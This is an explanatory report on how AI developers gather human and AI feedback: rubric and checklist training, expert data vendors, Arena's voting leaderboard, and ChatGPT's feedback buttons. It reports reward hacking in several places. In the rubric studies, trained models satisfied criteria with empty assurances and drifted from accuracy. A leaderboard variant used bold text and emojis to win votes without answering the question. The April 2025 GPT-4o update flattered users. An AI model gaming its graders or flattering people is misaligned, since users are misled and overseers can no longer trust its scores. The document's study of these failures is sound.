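*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few direct tests. It used checklists, which are rubrics made of yes-or-no questions. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. The same model then scored pairs of responses on every item, with small programs checking countable requirements such as the number of commas. The researchers trained a smaller model with DPO, using the higher-scoring responses as the "chosen" ones. They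 repeated the training using two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to pick the better responses.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all requirements met (%) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (%) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (% wins) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (% wins) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

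FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model meets the requirements in a request, and checklists did best on both. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness, and Skywork won there by a wide margin, which shrank to 4.4 points after a correction for length. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The checklists do seem to have helped, because when the same large model graded responses without them, the trained model got worse on all four measures. But no person wrote the checklists, so the experiment can't show whether expert rubrics are worth their price.

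Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at Scale AI, report a bigger advantage for rubrics, but over a different training method. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for, their rubric-trained model scored 35.9%. Models trained on an AI judge's overall grades scored 31.7% when the judge compared each answer with a reference answer and 23.9% when it had no reference. Neither of these models used a reward model trained on preferences, so the results don't show that rubrics work better than preference comparisons. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which probably helps a model trained with them.

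In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers' judgments matched the intended quality of responses more often when they compared pairs than when they scored responses with rubrics. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 practicing lawyers judged them. Each lawyer used rubrics written by other legal experts for some tasks and chose between pairs of responses for the rest. Lawyers preferred the response intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. With rubrics, they gave that response the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring with a rubric.

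Much of the lawyers' success may have come from preferring longer responses, since the better ones were usually longer. The researchers reversed which response was longer in 300 further comparisons and estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the advantage over chance. If that share applies to the main result, comparisons would have been right about 56% of the time without the effect of length, hardly better than the rubrics. But length can be a sign of quality in legal work, where a thorough memo covers more exceptions, so removing its whole effect would overcorrect.

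Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on either kind of judgment. The obvious next experiment is to train one model on the lawyers' comparisons and another on their rubric scores, then have different lawyers judge the results. Until somebody does this, the main reason to move expert work from comparisons to rubrics is convenience. Rubrics are easier to inspect and reuse, and a developer can correct a bad criterion without collecting new data.

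### How models learn to satisfy the list

Training can exploit flaws in a rubric just as it exploits a reward model's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using rubrics and a capable judge. Three stronger AI models then compared its answers with those from before training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

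The trained model's answers had become more complete, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, but less accurate, less relevant and nearly 3 points less concise. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking whether statements were true or penalizing unwanted content. It is much easier for an expert to list what a good answer must contain than to list all the ways it could mislead. In the overtime example, a lawyer who hadn't foreseen the mistake about signing away rights would have written a rubric that gave Answer B full marks.

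Judges also make mistakes, and these can become more common during training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three stronger judges disagreed when the training judge newly marked a criterion as satisfied. On medical questions, the rate of disagreement rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker judge sometimes gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, credited an answer with a point it never stated, or accepted a statement that was only on roughly the right topic. The better judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

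Some answers satisfy a criterion with almost no content. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when judges give high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice that lack the required content. "Courts will carefully consider all the circumstances of your work" might earn the 3 points for explaining control, though the user learns nothing from it. Viswanathan and colleagues saw a related problem when their model began to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer. They added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

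These experiments used small models and AI-written rubrics, and AI models also decided which answers were really better. More capable judges should make fewer marking errors, but if they follow the rubric, they can't make up for criteria it leaves out.

Experts also make mistakes when writing rubrics. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential. Still, human-written rubrics can be much more useful than AI-written ones. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people choosing between responses in 100 cases were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, got slightly better training results from AI-written rubrics (35.9%) than from human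 ones (34.8%), but their rubric-writing model had seen a good reference answer. Without it, the result fell to 32.0%. The expert's knowledge seems to matter most, and a developer may be able to pay experts for reference answers and have AI write the rubrics.

### Where human comparisons still come in

Yang and colleagues describe preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of feedback for training on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Preferences can also help produce rubrics. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracts written criteria from the human choices in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses ordinary preference pairs to train both a model that writes rubrics and a judge that applies them. But Auto-Rubric worked nearly as well when its criteria came from AI preferences, so producing rubrics this way may soon not require human preferences.

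Developers can combine several of these signals in one training run. For instance, a program can check the final number in a calculation while an AI judge grades the explanation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics did better than using either alone.

Experts also design tasks for simulated workplaces, where an AI agent might have to find a clause in a folder of contracts, correct it and email the client. A program can check that the right file changed, and the email can be graded against a rubric. The experts decide what counts as finishing the task, and may never compare two responses. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. Mercor's chief executive had personally backed Deeptune,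 according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

Vendors' plans give only a rough idea of where spending is growing, because figures from the leading labs are not available. Surge's main product is now environments. When Mercor announced its latest financing in November 2026, it promised more evaluations and environments and did not mention preference ratings. Human comparisons are still used, but vendors no longer present them as their main source of growth.

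### Revenue, pay and a $20 billion valuation

Three friends from a high-school debate team founded Mercor in 2023 to build AI tools for recruiting. They later turned to supplying training data and evaluations. Recruiting is still central to the business, and Mercor uses AI to interview candidates.

In July 2026, the technology news site The Information reported Mercor's finances from a company document. According to a summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to its experts.

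Mercor's chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train models. Two thirds of $614 million, or about $410 million, divided equally among them would give each about $82 for six months. At an average of $100 an hour, it would pay for only about 3,900 people working full time. Most of the five million must therefore do little or no paid work for Mercor.

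Rates for experts depend heavily on the field and who is hiring. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers recruited through another vendor, Snorkel AI, at $125 an hour, within the range that DataAnnotation advertises for specialists. They valued the time of lawyers at large firms, who took part through their firms' volunteer programs, at $1,000 an hour. A vendor that pays $125 an hour will find it hard to hire people whose ordinary work is worth eight times as much, unless they are between jobs or curious about AI.

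Mercor kept about 33% of its revenue as gross profit in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27% in 2025, and expects to keep 56% by 2030. Most of its direct costs are payments to experts, but it could raise its margin without cutting hourly pay if it sold the same dataset or environment to several customers, and it already offers off-the-shelf data. It also expects less than a third of its revenue to come from AI labs by 2030, as banks and other large companies buy evaluations of their own AI agents. For now it depends on a few labs, and it competes for their budgets with Scale, Surge and the public voting site Arena.

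On November 10, 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation in October 2025. NVIDIA was among the investors. The round included a sale of employees' shares, so not all of the money was for expanding the business.

### Monitored computers and paused work

In a class action in Northern California, workers accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the data with its clients. They also say Mercor broke federal rules by sharing background checks and other vetting data with partners, and that it used recordings of job interviews to train AI models. Mercor said it strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits" and would answer them in court, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

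A vendor that pays by the hour has reason to check that people are working and that they aren't having a chatbot write the rubric. But monitoring professionals is riskier, because a lawyer's or doctor's screen may show confidential documents from another job. The workers also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. An expert who wants to write a realistic task is strongly tempted to start from a real document at work, and neither the vendor nor the lab can easily tell.

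In spring 2026, after an attack on Mercor's systems, people working for Meta through Mercor couldn't log any hours. One of their projects, Chordus, was meant to teach models to check their answers against several websites. Mercor tried to find them other work, according to LLMBase's *Meta pauses Mercor partnership after data breach exposes AI training secrets*, a summary of reporting by WIRED.

### The March 2026 breach

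The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library that programs use to send requests to different AI models. A group known as TeamPCP published a version containing malicious code, and organizations that installed it exposed their systems. This is called a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker gets in through software the victim trusts. Mercor confirmed on March 31 that it was among the victims and told its staff that thousands of other organizations were too. According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*, the company said that its security team had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating.

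A different group, Lapsus$, claimed to have the stolen files. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, reported that the group claimed about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte database. Social Media Today reported that samples the hackers shared included internal Slack messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI. The samples are better evidence than the claimed total, since extortion gangs have reason to exaggerate what they hold.

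The labs worried most about their training methods. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) describes the datasets Mercor makes for them as closely guarded ingredients of their models. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely and hadn't resumed it by late July. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, and said the incident didn't affect its users' data. These reports show that the methods were at risk, but not that any rival obtained them.

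People whose personal information may have leaked also sued. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a class action covering more than 40,000 people. The harm to them could continue after any contract ends, because contractors can't replace their recorded faces and voices the way a lab can rewrite its rubrics.

### One vendor for several rivals

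If five labs each use a separate vendor, and each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance that at least one lab loses data is about 10%, but the chance that all five do is almost zero. If all five share one vendor with the same risk, a breach is less likely overall, but it exposes all of them at once. The average number of labs exposed per year is 0.1 in both cases. But the shared vendor is a much more attractive target, because one breach yields five companies' secrets, so its risk probably won't stay at 2%, though its size may let it pay for better security than five small vendors could.

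The move to rubrics makes each leak more damaging. Someone who steals a set of comparisons has to work out what the lab wanted, and the responses may come from a model the lab has already replaced. Someone who steals a rubric can read in plain language what the lab considers a good answer and how much each part counts. A competitor could give the rubric to its own AI judge and start training the same day. Stolen tasks that were meant for testing also lose their value once another model has trained on them.

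Most large labs buy data from several vendors, which protects their supply better than their secrets. When Meta paused its work with Mercor, it could send new projects to other vendors. But each additional vendor that sees a lab's plans is another place they can leak from. A lab can reduce the damage by giving each vendor only part of a project and requiring vendors to delete finished work.

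## Arena: free public votes and how AI companies use them

Scale, Surge and Mercor pay people to judge responses. Arena, a public website, gets judgments free from its users, who in return can try many companies' AI models without paying, including some not yet available elsewhere. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the site in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. Its leaderboard ranks models by users' votes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the leaderboard when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

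### One vote

In Arena's "battle" mode, a user types a question, such as how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the site shows responses from two unnamed models. The user picks the better response or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. If the user continues the chat, Arena draws two new models.

The user may not know whether the advice is right, and if they vote before trying it on the carpet, they can only judge how plausible it seems.

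A vote counts toward the ranking only if the user casts it before seeing the models' names, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In "Side by Side" mode, users choose the two models, so Arena stores those votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking. "Direct" mode is an ordinary chat with one model. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of direct chats into battles, and in May it began counting those votes too, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In these battles, users favored the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

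Arena also discards some votes. It limits how many battles it keeps for each very common prompt, which filters out about 10% of votes. It drops conversations in which users try to make a model identify itself, for example by asking its name. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users whose voting patterns suggest they are choosing arbitrarily.

### What Arena stores and who receives it

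In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal list six fields for each vote: the prompt, the two responses, the names of the two models and the user's choice. Arena's records include the models' names, unlike HelpSteer2's, so a researcher can check for position bias by comparing battles where the same two models appeared in opposite positions.

LMArena's *Privacy Policy* also lists metadata on who collected the content, when and where, and on whether the user highlighted or copied a response. Copying a response is a kind of unsolicited judgment, since people mostly copy text they intend to use.

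The rules on sharing have changed as the site has grown. The table compares the May 2024 policy of LMSYS (2024), the research group that then helped run the site, with Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

| | May 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the public | 20% of votes, with prompts, responses and model names | "Portions" of the data |
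| Data for makers of unreleased models | The score and up to 20% of the votes | The results and conversation data |
| Will the public later get the data that makers receive? | Yes | No such promise |
| Votes needed for a score | Enough for a stable score | Enough for a stable score, and at least 1,000 |
| Testing several private variants | Not mentioned | Allowed |

The third row shows the most important change. In 2024, a company could get early access only to data that the site would later publish. The 2026 policy does not have this condition, so a company may receive conversations that its competitors and outside researchers never see.

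Arena's FAQ is also unclear about how much of a conversation the public gets. Arena says in one answer that it openly shares conversations in research datasets, but in another that the available data includes prompts, model pairings and votes, not full conversation logs.

Arena removes personal and sensitive information before it shares data, but this doesn't fully protect users who type private details into a prompt, because the prompt goes to the models first. Arena's *Privacy Policy* warns that outside AI providers may access and use personal information that users share.

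### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, but it gives one score to each model instead of one to each response. It reports the scores on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}.$$

If model A scores 1,300 and model B scores 1,200, A should win 64% of their battles, counting a tie as half a win. With a 17-point lead, A should win only 52%. The 73% preference in the Moon example would correspond to a gap of about 173 points.

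Measuring a small lead takes many votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, its true win rate could easily be anywhere from 47% to 53%, or about 22 rating points either way. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take more than 18,000 votes. Two neighboring models on the leaderboard can therefore swap places by chance.

Popular models appear in more battles than others. Since July 2025, Arena has given each battle less weight the more common its matchup is, so that the most frequent matchups don't dominate the scores. This widened the margins of error, and more models now tie.

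### How style control works

Users tend to prefer longer responses with more formatting. Arena's style control estimates how much of a model's success comes from these features and leaves that part out of its score. It does this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}\right),$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two responses and $\gamma$ is the effect of length, which Arena estimates from all the votes together with the models' scores. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text.

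Suppose model A always writes 600 words, model B always writes 300, and A wins 60% of their battles. Without style control, A leads by log(60/40), or 0.41, which is 70 points on Arena's scale. The length term is (600 − 300)/900, or one third. If $\gamma$ is 0.6, length accounts for 0.2 of the 0.41, and A's lead shrinks to about 36 points. At equal lengths, A would win about 55% of the time. Arena can't estimate $\gamma$ from these two models' battles alone, because A is always longer, so it has to use battles between models whose lengths vary.

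Style control can take away credit a model deserves when its response is longer because it covers something the other leaves out. It also corrects only for features that Arena measures, so a confident or flattering tone can still win votes. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect for search answers and went back to the ordinary formula for that leaderboard.

### Llama 4 Maverick

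In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the leaderboard, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. But Arena's users had judged a different version from the one people could download. It was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta had customized it to appeal to human raters.

According to Surge AI, the customized version responded to "what time is it?" with bold text, emojis and several bulleted options, but didn't answer the question.

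In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could read the responses, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules. The April 2026 policy lets companies list a model up to two weeks before its release if they confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test it again.

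That policy also let companies choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A company could use one to make a model's responses friendlier or longer without changing the model. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions this option.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Maverick's experimental version was one of many that Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, plus 16 more on its vision leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. A company could see the score of every variant and publish only the best. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began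 the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than they expected.

Testing many variants raises the top score even if they are all equally good. With 27 identical variants and 1,000 votes for each, the luckiest would score about 22 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, the gain can be much larger. Singh and colleagues simulated this case but reported inconsistent results: about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

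Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. By Arena's own analysis, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and this advantage disappears as new votes come in. That is plausible for the part of the advantage that comes from luck, because further votes correct it, but any part that comes from a real difference in quality remains. Arena considers it a good thing if its votes help a company find its best model. The remaining complaint is that this is unfair to a company that tests only one variant, because it can't choose the best of several.

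Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

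The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues said that Cohere had never tested private variants before their experiments. The May 2024 policy allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them, but it didn't mention testing many variants at once, so a small lab could easily have assumed that it had only one try.

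### Who gets the data

A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt the site sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample. Companies also receive more prompts when they enter more variants of a model. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, their share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

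"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. This is partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for any model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena said that it shows the best models more often because users like them, and that the biggest companies tend to have several of the best models.

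Arena also objected that the paper counted open models as only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when the correct figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight models, and the two add up to 38.6%.

To find out whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures of examples that differed only in the proportion from Arena battles. Each run had the same number of training steps. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, whose prompts come from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each model's responses against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

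| Training examples from Arena (%) | ArenaHard win rate (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the model had adapted to Arena without improving in general. The adaptation is well supported, but the lack of general improvement is less certain. Practice at answering chat users' questions probably wouldn't improve a multiple-choice score much, and MMLU doesn't measure whether the responses became more useful to people outside Arena.

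Arena objected that the experiment doesn't measure how much a model would gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation shows that ArenaHard can rank a varied group of models, but training on Arena examples might improve a model's results with the AI judge, GPT-4o, more than with human voters. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data gives an advantage, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be in human votes.

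One reason for the advantage is that Arena's users repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company that has one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts that models will be tested on the next month.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy a year later.

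| Recommendation | April 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, including private ones | Private results go only to the company, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose matchups that most reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances for public models, with more battles for new and leading ones |
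| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena therefore fully adopted only the last recommendation. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, when Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort the ranking because a retired model's score depends on the prompts people used while it was active. If a model is good at Russian and Arena retires it before Russian prompts become common, its score will stay too low.

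In its reply to the paper, Arena also promised a change of its own. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The rule it introduced in September 2025 covers more models but is less precise. Any model that users judged anonymously before its release now has a "preliminary" score until it has "enough fresh votes".

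In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposes a different solution, releasing all the data. Limits on variants would leave the large companies with the data they already have, whereas full release would let everyone train on the same votes. LMSYS had held back 80% of its data in 2024 to make it harder for developers to tailor their models to the leaderboard. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts that full release would lead developers to do this, but he considers it unfair only if some can do it much more than others. He also argues that if everyone did it, people would have to think about how much a high rank is worth. Full release would be fairer than the present system, but it would also publish many more conversations from people who came to the site for a free chatbot.

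### Careless and dishonest votes

Arena doesn't pay its users or test them before they vote, so some probably click without reading. Zhao and colleagues studied the effect by replacing some of 55,000 published votes on 64 models with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three models they tracked rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st.

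Random votes mostly pull every model toward a 50% win rate. If a model truly wins 64% of its battles and a tenth of the votes become random, it wins 62.6%, and its lead shrinks from 100 points to about 90. The order changes when models' scores are close enough for a little noise to reverse them. The three models together also appeared in less than 10% of the battles, which makes their ranks easier to move. A shift of five places in the middle of the table is therefore less significant than it sounds. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are careless.

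Deliberate votes for one model distort the ranking more because they all favor the same model. When Zhao and colleagues assumed that 10% of the votes came from someone promoting a model, the three models rose by four, nine and seven places. In October 2024, the researchers also cast 100 automated votes on the live site, all ties to avoid affecting the ranking, and its bot checks didn't stop them. Arena has since added its filter for unusual voting patterns, but a cheat could try to evade it by voting normally most of the time.

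Careful raters also disagree with each other, so removing everyone who disagrees with the majority wouldn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge responses to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" Agreement was very low on every aspect the students judged, including reasoning and writing style.

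Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the user preferred a response claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning response got a detail of *The Wizard of Oz* wrong and the losing one had it right. Surge says users skim the responses for only two seconds before they vote.

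Surge competes with Arena for the same customers, so it has a reason to make free votes look bad. Its examples of individual mistakes are convincing, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because random choices would disagree with Surge about half the time. If the 500 votes were typical, Arena's users would be no better than chance by Surge's standards, but millions of votes do separate strong models from weak ones. Some of the disagreement must come from close calls, since even Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own raters only about 63% of the time. A more useful review would report how often two of Surge's raters, working separately, agreed on the same 500 votes.

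### From research project to business

In 2024 Arena was funded only by gifts, including computing power and the use of companies' models. It became a company in April 2025 and said then that it hadn't fully worked out its business model. That September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI labs and other businesses. Customers get a detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users, along with samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery dates.

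The service's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if they test less. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

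According to Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Arena's customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. Asplund compares this with Mercor, which charges labs $60 to $200 an hour for experts. Arena pays to run the models but gets the judgments for free.

Arena now earns its money from the companies it ranks. It has promised to evaluate every model by the same method, and its chief executive told the podcast Latent Space that companies can't pay to get on or off the leaderboard. There is no evidence that any company has bought a better rank. A conflict of interest is more likely over private testing, because a strict limit on how many model variants a company can test would make the leaderboard fairer but could also reduce how much testing Arena sells.

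Free votes don't guarantee a profitable business. Yupp, a rival that also let people compare models for free, had raised $33 million. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs but announced on March 31, 2026 that it was closing because it hadn't found enough demand for its product, according to ifeng's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Arena still had at least two direct competitors, although The Next Web concluded that it had none left. Design Arena, which Sacra profiles, has users rank four anonymous versions of a website, game or image. In September 2025, Scale AI launched a leaderboard based on unpaid votes, as Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports.

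### How many votes Arena has

LMSYS reported over 800,000 votes in May 2024, and Zhao and colleagues give a total of 2,011,939 for October 6 of that year. Both totals seem to include every comparison since the launch. By September 2025, LMArena was reporting more than 2 million votes a month.

In February 2026, Arena said that "5+ million real-world votes" powered Max, a new product that sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well. At 2 million votes a month, users would have cast that many in less than three months, so the 5 million must be a selection of all the votes cast.

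The biggest discrepancy dates from June 29, 2026, when The Next Web reported more than 10 million votes and Arena announced more than 82 million. In the same announcement, Arena also reported 10 million monthly users, so The Next Web may have confused the two figures. The 82 million probably includes votes on images and video, and perhaps votes that don't count toward any ranking. Arena also announced 700 million conversations, most of which ended without a vote.

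The leaderboard's "total votes" rose in August 2025 because Arena started to include battles against models it no longer listed. Arena had already been using those battles to calculate scores, so the ranking didn't change.

### Ranking models and training them

Arena publishes its code and some of its data, so outsiders can check how it turns votes into rankings, though they can't reproduce the exact leaderboard without the rest of the votes.

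Companies also use votes to decide which variant to release. Arena says in its FAQ that users' feedback can influence "which models move forward". The released model then reflects what Arena's users like, even without training on their votes, because the company has discarded the variants they liked less.

Much less is known about training. Arena says it gives companies conversation data to help them improve their models, and Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies use this data to gain an advantage on the leaderboard. Neither shows that a particular company trained a model on Arena's votes. Even for Maverick, Arena said only that Meta optimized it for human preference, which Meta could have done with ratings it had bought. The Cohere experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it tested training a model to imitate example responses, not fitting a reward model to users'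 choices or training on those choices with DPO.

The clearest documented uses of Arena's votes are by Arena itself. It built Max on users' votes, and it trained an earlier model, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, on past votes to predict which models would do best on a given prompt (Zhang 2025, *LMArena*). Both choose between existing models without changing how those models write.

A lab would have good reasons to train on the votes. The prompts come from people who wanted an answer. When the lab tests an unreleased model, one response in each battle also comes from that model, so the data is partly on-policy. But the votes favor long and heavily formatted responses, and style control adjusts only the published scores. A reward model trained on the votes would therefore learn the same preference unless the lab made its own correction.

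## ChatGPT's feedback buttons and the April 2025 update

ChatGPT has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each response. Like Arena's voters, the people who click them ask their own questions, but OpenAI both runs the platform and trains the model, and it can use the ratings to train the next version. It did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

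### Clicks, choices and habits

The thumbs buttons collect absolute ratings. ChatGPT also occasionally asks users to compare two responses. Without asking users anything, OpenAI can measure whether they continue the conversation or return the next day, among other behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company looks at all of these in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get a new version of the model and the rest keep the old one.

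*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot give a heart, or "Love reaction", to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, collecting a million hearts takes a billion messages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, so two responses per user would have been enough. The hearts were concentrated in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, so a model trained on them learns mostly from those conversations.

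### What companies keep after a click

A user who clicks a feedback button shares the conversation as well as the rating, even if they have opted out of training on their conversations. The table summarizes the consumer terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google's column applies to users who have turned off the "Keep activity" setting.

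| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes with the rating | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, including custom styles and preferences | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps |
| How long the company keeps it | No period given | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Possible use in training after an opt-out | Yes | Yes, since the terms make no exception | Yes |

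Someone who has opted out of training may therefore hand over a medical conversation by clicking thumbs down on a bad answer. The click can also extend how long Google stores a chat, from the normal 72 hours when the activity setting is off to three years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes an ordinary chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, but keeps feedback for five years.

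Anthropic and Google both separate feedback from the user's account. This protects users only partly, because the conversation may include their name or employer. The separation also makes it harder for the companies to tell whether the same few people keep rewarding flattery.

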